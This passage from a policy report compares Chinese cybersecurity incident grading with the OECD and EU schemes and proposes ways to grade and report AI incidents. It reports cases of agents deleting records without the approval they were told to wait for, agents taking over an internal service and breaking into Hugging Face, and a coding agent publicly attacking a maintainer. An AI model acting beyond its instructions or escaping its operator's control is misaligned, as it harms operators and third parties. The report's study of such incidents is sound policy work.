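| The AI agent's part | One sentence under the cause | Direct cause; name and version; task; level of autonomy | One sentence under the cause |
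| Evidence | The ministry has sealed the server's disks | No field | Missing |

Converting an incident report to the OECD form drops the category, grade and province, which a Chinese emergency office needs first to tell who should take charge. The length of the outage, which can decide the grade of an incident in a critical system, is kept only if someone included it in the description.

Converting an OECD report back to the Chinese form loses information that an AI regulator needs. The OECD form records the agent as the direct cause, with a name and version number that a computer could search for across thousands of reports. The Chinese form reduces all of this to a sentence in a text box. If another ministry's report calls the same agent "office automation software", regulators may not connect the two reports.

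"High" is the better answer for the autonomy field, because the form asks for the highest level of autonomy and the agent's permissions let it delete records by itself. An official might choose low autonomy, with a human in the loop, because the ministry had told the agent to wait for approval. However, the agent deleted the records without waiting.

### Sharing reports without sharing grades

Chinese and European officials could exchange useful reports without agreeing on how serious an incident is, as long as they exchanged the facts behind the grade. A short shared record would contain:

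- the date and time, and the country where the harm occurred;
- the name, version and developer of the AI system;
- the system's part in the incident, in the OECD's terms, such as direct cause or contributing factor;
- whether harm has happened or could still happen;
- the numbers of deaths, injuries and people affected, the money lost and the hours of outage;
- what the operator has done, and whether the system is still running.

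In the ministry's case, a Chinese reader would conclude from the 25 million yuan bill that the incident was major. A European reader would see no deaths, no lasting disruption and a bill that the ministry could pay, and might conclude that it was not serious. Neither would have to accept the other's conclusion. The OECD's framework already covers most of the record's contents. The main additions are the time of day, the hours of outage and whether the system is still running. The Chinese form would need separate fields for the AI system and its role in the incident.

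The best argument for trying to share a format is that AI products carry the same faults across borders. If a version of OpenClaw deletes databases in Wuxi, it will probably do so in Warsaw too. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format now, because aligning separate schemes later would be costly. The Commission's draft guidance is already meant to align with the OECD framework, so a Chinese format that matched the OECD's would largely match Europe's as well.

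There is also a security argument for classifying incidents. *National Cyber Incident Classification* (2025), a handbook from the OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states, describes national classification systems as a shared language that helps to prevent misunderstanding, misattribution and escalation. It reports that 35 of those states have such a system or plan one. China is not an OSCE member, but the dispute between Anthropic and Beijing over GTG-1002 is the kind of case these systems are meant to help with. Both sides could have discussed a record that listed the tool, the dates and the losses without naming a culprit.

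The case against governments sharing incident reports is mostly about trust. A report on a break-in can reveal which systems are weak, and an attacker could use the steps to reproduce an incident, which the OECD framework has a field for, as instructions. Governments would probably never report incidents involving state secrets to a foreign office. They could also send trivial reports and withhold important ones, and the recipient would have no way to check.

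European officials would be right to refuse any reports Chinese officials shared about chatbots that violated core socialist values, because the reports would contain speech that is lawful in European countries and might include details about the people involved.

Governments may also have little to exchange at first, because they can't share what companies haven't told them. The Measures would have produced few reports on the five cases, and Article 73 will probably produce none before December 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

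These objections are strongest for attacks and political speech, and much weaker for ordinary malfunctions. Reporting that version 4 of an agent forgets its instructions when an inbox is large, for example, reveals no state secrets. CNCERT already publishes warnings about such products, and the OECD's monitor already collects press reports about them. Officials could start by adding the version number, the type of harm and the number of people affected to CNCERT's warnings.

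## Ways to change the standard for AI

Of the five cases, only the break-ins at Hugging Face and at GTG-1002's victims clearly fit the Standard's categories, as network attacks. Summer Yue's lost emails fit data security, but that label doesn't show that an agent deleted them. Grok's images fit information content only if an assessor sets aside the definition of an incident, and Astra's hacking ability fits only a catch-all subcategory of security hazard.

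Grades work best for a loss that one victim can see and count. "General" is about right for one emptied mailbox, and "relatively major" for a bank that loses 1.5 million customers' records. The scheme fails for other incidents, for different reasons. Astra damaged nothing, and Grok's images damaged no network, system or data. Each of Grok's images and OpenClaw's deletions is also too small to matter on its own, although thousands of them may share a cause. In the Hugging Face attack and the GTG-1002 campaign, the victims had the duty to report, although the AI companies knew things that the victims did not.

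A wider definition of an incident would include Astra and Grok, and a counting rule would count the deletions together. But no change to the Standard could have made OpenAI report the attack on Hugging Face, because the Measures determine who must report.

### A test of escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues say that nobody before them had tested criteria for escalating AI incidents against real cases. They started with 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight, which an assessor works through in order:

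1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did the system help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did somebody steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
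6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault present elsewhere?

The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". The criteria determine only whether other countries need to act, so a discarded incident may still be serious domestically.

Five of the ten incidents were escalated: the GTG-1002 campaign, the Grok deepfakes, signs of mental health crises among ChatGPT users, a Russian military intelligence campaign of AI-written fake news, and a network of more than 280 websites that fed pro-Kremlin claims into chatbots' training data. The two that led to alerts were a database that an AI agent platform had left exposed and a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The three discarded incidents were an alleged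 ricin plot in India, the use of AI to pick military targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the questions. Nobody had confirmed that AI helped the accused, who already knew some toxicology, so the case apparently never reached the question about weapons. In the first hours of an incident, officials will often not know whether AI helped.

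Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four faults in the design of existing rules:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see a thief copy its model but never learn what the thief did with it.
- **Judging each incident alone.** Many small harms with one cause never reach the threshold.
- **Legal tests that nobody can apply to data.** The EU's "infringement of obligations" is an example. California's SB 53 has the opposite problem. Its limits are clear but very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below them.
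- **Looking for an event where the harm is continuous.** These are the "standing conditions", such as dependence on a chatbot.

China mostly avoids untestable rules, because the Measures' annex uses quantities an operator can count in yuan, hours and people. The Standard has the other three faults, although the Guide's five-in-a-day rule is a small step towards counting incidents together.

They also argue that triggers depend on agreed definitions, and that those definitions depend on data somebody holds. A clause about loss of control achieves little if no operator keeps the logs that would show it had happened.

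Their test was a desk exercise in which the people who wrote the criteria also chose the incidents, applied the criteria and judged whether the results were right. They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every AI risk and that other assessors might have decided differently. Because they chose the incidents to cover high-risk areas, the test also gives little evidence of how many trivial incidents the criteria would escalate, which is what a regulator would most want to know before adopting them.

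Two of the five escalations are also hard to reconcile with the scoring. The mental health crises and the Grok deepfakes scored no higher than level 3 in any category, and the threshold is level 4. Gomez and colleagues escalated them anyway by assessing the harm in aggregate, although their scale has no way to add up harm across categories.

The test helps find gaps, but it does not show that these eight criteria would work in a Chinese cyberspace office. The sample clauses below were written for this report and borrow from Gomez and colleagues and from Chinese rules where these offer something an official could apply.

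### AI subcategories within the ten categories

The smallest change would keep the ten categories and add AI subcategories to them:

> If an AI system took part in an incident, the assessor uses these subcategories: (a) under data security, loss or alteration of data by an AI system; (b) under network attack, attack by an AI system; (c) under information content, harmful output of an AI system; (d) under improper operation, action by an AI system against its instructions; (e) under security hazard, dangerous capability of an AI model. The assessor records whether the AI system's part is known or suspected. Subcategories (c) and (e) can apply without damage to a network, system or data.

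The final sentence removes the conflict with the definition of an incident, so Grok's images and Astra would both count. The "known or suspected" mark lets a victim file before anyone has confirmed the cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing classification of AI failures that similarly marks its labels as "known" or "potential".

The 400 refunds that a company's AI service issued against orders did not fit any of the ten types well, but they would go under (d). Yue's emails would fit both (a) and (d), so the Standard would need another rule for choosing between them. The actions of OpenAI's agents would still fall under several categories, with the attack on Hugging Face under (b) and the posts on the German wiki under (c).

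A separate field for the AI system would work better. An assessor would choose an ordinary category and then record the system's name, version and role in the incident, so officials could search for one product across all ten categories. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a database can use several classifications at once, because classifications by cause and by harm are useful for different questions. The field could also use Kumakaw's distinction between failures "on" an AI product, such as a chatbot's invented facts, and harm that people cause "via" one, such as generated misinformation. Yue's deletion would be recorded as "on" and the GTG-1002 campaign as "via".

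None of this changes a grade. Astra would still be general, and so would each deepfake.

The burden is correspondingly small, since the change creates no new duty to report. The main task would be for TC260 to revise the Guide too. Lexis China shows that the Guide cites the Standard by its year, and a dated reference normally stays with the old edition. Local rules would follow slowly. Beijing's guide for government departments was still a draft in 2025, two years after the Standard's current edition came out.

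Subcategories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification of AI methods made before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A field for a product's name and version would not have this problem.

Establishing what part the AI system played in an incident is harder than recording it. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that root causes are harder to find because an AI system's internal logic is difficult to understand. Operators would therefore often enter "suspected," and some would blame the AI for their own staff's mistakes. Even so, a record with an unreliable field is more useful than one that omits the AI system.

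### More grading elements

A second approach would add elements to the grade, so that an assessor considers more than the affected object, business loss and social harm:

> For an incident that involves an AI system, the assessor also considers:
>
> (a) Loss of control. The grade is at least relatively major if the system enters an outside network against its instructions, or if it keeps violating its instructions for an hour after its operator finds out.
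>
> (b) Irreversible harm to people. The grade is at least relatively major if one person dies or suffers serious, irreversible harm, and at least major if two people die.
>
> (c) Possible harm. The grade is relatively major if the operator finds a fault or ability that could readily cause a major incident.
>
> (d) Spread. Incidents caused by the same fault in the same version within 30 days count as one.

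In the notation of the 2007 rule, the grade becomes

*G* = min(1 + *i* + *l*, *s*, *c*, *r*, *p*),

where *c*, *r* and *p* are the grades for loss of control, irreversible harm and possible harm, each set to 4 if it does not apply. Spread has no letter because it is a counting rule. It changes the loss *l* and the social harm *s* before anyone works out the grade.

Some of these elements have Chinese precedents. The grading rules for data incidents at banks and insurers rate a leak of sensitive data as relatively major if it does a person harm that is impossible or very costly to undo. Beijing's grading criteria for vaccine incidents add up similar harms from one batch. If officials suspect that a batch caused one death, the incident is relatively major, and two such deaths within a short period make it major. When rare or unexpected reactions look alike, come from closely related batches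 and occur close together in time and place, the incident is relatively major if they affect more than five people and major if they affect more than ten.

A version number identifies an AI system much as a batch number identifies a vaccine. The word "suspected" also matters, because it lets officials act before a laboratory has proved the link. The comparison is weaker when a fault affects people across the country, because the vaccine criteria apply to cases that are close together.

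The table applies the sample clause to cases that the current scheme grades low or leaves out.

| Case | Grade under the 2007 rule | Grade with the new elements | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw empties one mailbox | General at most | General at most | None |
| OpenAI's agents take over its internal service | Probably general | Relatively major | Loss of control |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | General or relatively major | Relatively major | Loss of control |
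| A chatbot's advice kills one user | General, if an incident at all | Relatively major | Irreversible harm |
| One sexual deepfake of a real person | General, if an incident at all | Relatively major, if the harm is serious | Irreversible harm |
| 3 million Grok images | Depends on how the platform counts | Probably major, as one incident | Spread |
| OpenAI finds Astra's hacking ability | General, if an incident at all | Relatively major | Possible harm |

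The change would have mattered most for OpenAI's internal service. Staff discovered the takeover by 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With the change, a Chinese company in the same position would have had a relatively major incident on its own network before any outsider was harmed, if its staff had recognised that agents were responsible and let them continue for another hour.

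Without the one-hour limit, a single emptied inbox would be graded relatively major in a case like Yue's, because she could not stop her agent from her phone. The word "people" in (b) similarly keeps the loss of a file without a backup from counting as irreversible harm.

The criteria for irreversible harm and spread also depend on each other. At the rate Genevieve Oh measured, a platform that graded each deepfake as relatively major would have had up to 6,700 incidents to report an hour, but the counting rule combines them into one. The rule would also cover the chatbot that gives four users a day the wrong dose and so never reaches the Guide's limit of five. After 30 days, the provider would have one incident affecting 120 users.

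GTG-1002 is the exception, because the incident at each victim would keep its old grade. People directed the model, so nobody lost control of it, and the campaign did not depend on a single fault in one model version.

Adding elements makes high grades more common even if incidents are no more serious, because the most serious result sets the grade. Suppose each element produces too high a grade in 5% of incidents, and these errors are independent. With two routes to a grade, as in the 2007 rule, about 10% of incidents (1 − 0.95²) get too high a grade. With five routes, about 23% do (1 − 0.95⁵).

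Including possible harm in the standard would add the most reports. According to China Briefing (2026), China had more than 700 registered generative AI models at the end of 2025. If providers reported one worrying fault per model each month, the authorities would receive at least 8,400 reports a year about harm that had not happened. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff have to check large numbers of automatic alerts by hand.

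Regulators also could not check many of these judgements. An estimate of possible harm can move a finding from the lowest grade to the highest, as the Astra example showed, and even harm that has already happened is hard to rate consistently. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that curators at the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings because they lack information. Those curators had no stake in the ratings, unlike a company grading its own failure.

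TC260's draft national standard of 15 July 2026 is close to the possible-harm element, but it grades AI applications instead of incidents. It would give each application one of five security levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", based on the probability and severity of its risks. According to China Briefing, the level depends on where the application is used, what task it does, and how capable and autonomous it is. If these factors give different levels, the strictest applies. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics.

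These levels could provide the risk rating that would count towards the importance of the affected object, as in the earlier example of a stolen model. The draft is still some way from final, though. Both China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* give 13 September 2027 as the end of the comment period. The year may be a mistake for 2026, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out.

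Irreversible harm and spread are worth adding to the Standard as grading criteria, because officials can assess them by counting deaths and matching version numbers, and Chinese regulators already use both ideas. Loss of control is worth trying as a criterion if it is defined narrowly, such as by entry into an outside network, which leaves evidence. Possible harm is too easy to dispute, so a confidential warning system would suit it better than a grade.

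### A separate scale for AI incidents

The most ambitious option is to leave the Standard unchanged and write a separate scale for AI. China has done this for other subjects. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents has its own four grades, and Cangxi County's cybersecurity plan leaves information content incidents to a separate plan.

A new scale could start from harm to people, as the EU and the OECD do, and include events that have not yet hurt anyone:

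| AI level | Condition | Handle as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than five deaths, or an AI system that nobody can stop disrupts critical infrastructure | Particularly major |
| 2 | Two to five deaths, or serious lasting harm to more than 1,000 people | Major |
| 3 | One death, serious lasting harm to one person, or a system that enters an outside network against its instructions | Relatively major |
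| 4 | Any lesser harm | General |
| Warning | A near miss or dangerous ability, without harm | No grade; confidential notice to CNCERT |

The death limits for levels 2 and 3 follow the Beijing vaccine criteria, and the other figures are illustrations. The conversion clause would read:

If an AI incident is also a cybersecurity incident, the operator grades it on both scales and files one report. The more serious grade determines the reporting deadline and who commands the response.

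The clause converts an AI level into a deadline and a chain of command, and nobody would use it to convert in the other direction. It avoids the problem with a conversion table between the Chinese grades and the OECD's classes because it does not equate one death with a leak of a million records.

Yue's emails would be level 4 and the attack on Hugging Face level 3. The Grok images would be level 2 if more than 1,000 people suffered serious lasting harm, which seems likely. Astra would produce a warning, the most sensible result any of the designs gives it. The operator needs both scales, as the espionage campaign shows. The campaign would be only level 4 because no system disobeyed its user and nobody died, but the theft from the central government agency would still be particularly major, since the more serious result applies.

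Running two scales causes problems, as Shenzhen has already found in another field. Explaining a 2024 standard for coding city incidents, the city's market regulator said that departments' categories had overlapped because each department followed its own sector's standards. Cases did not pass smoothly between offices, and officials struggled to compile statistics. The city responded with a single list of codes.

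Companies already report incidents to several authorities. The law firm Han Kun advises that companies may also have to report an incident covered by the Measures to the police within 24 hours if someone has broken into a computer system, and to the industry ministry within two days if it involves a security flaw in a network product. In finance, the first report may be due within an hour. A bank whose AI agent leaks customer data would have to grade the leak under both the annex and the rules for banks, and a separate scale for AI incidents would add a third.

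The new scale would also depend on deciding whether an event is an AI incident, which seems to be why Gomez and colleagues left the ricin plot out of their test. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish classifications, which can coexist, from definitions, which set people's obligations and so must eventually agree. By that reasoning, a second definition of an incident would cause much more trouble than an extra field on a form. If an AI company's cooling pump breaks and its medical chatbot goes offline, two offices using different definitions could argue over who is in charge while patients wait.

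A separate AI scale also has no obvious law to attach to. China Briefing reports that the legislature took a comprehensive AI law off its 2025 agenda and that China has chosen pilots, standards and narrower rules instead. A separate scale would make more sense if one agency became responsible for AI injuries in hospitals, cars and schools. As long as CAC receives most of the reports, it could get much of the benefit of a separate scale by adding deaths and lasting harm to the existing elements.

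### A clause for the provider

All three designs leave the duty to report with the operator of the damaged network. To change that, CAC would have to amend the Measures, which it could do without waiting for TC260 to revise the Standard. The new clause might read:

> If a provider learns that its AI system carried out, or was used in, a successful intrusion into another organisation's network, the provider must notify that organisation and the provincial cyberspace administration within four hours. One report satisfies this duty and any duty to report the same facts under the rules on generative AI and deep synthesis.

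If a Chinese company had been in OpenAI's place, this clause would have required it to report the Medicare break-in by 12 August at the latest, instead of 10 September. In a case like GTG-1002, the provider would have had to warn each victim as soon as it confirmed a break-in there, without waiting to map the whole campaign.

The word "successful" limits the number of reports, since most attempts in a campaign like GTG-1002 may fail. But a provider often can't tell whether an attack worked, so some successful attacks may go unreported. A regulator could check a late report against the provider's logs, but would find it much harder to prove that the provider should have noticed sooner.

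The sentence about one report is there because AI providers in China already have overlapping duties. Besides Article 14 of the 2023 generative AI rules, Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists the deep synthesis rules of January 2023, which require deepfake services to remove illegal or harmful content, keep records and report to CAC. A Chinese service like Grok would probably fall under both, so a third report about the same images would add work but no new information.
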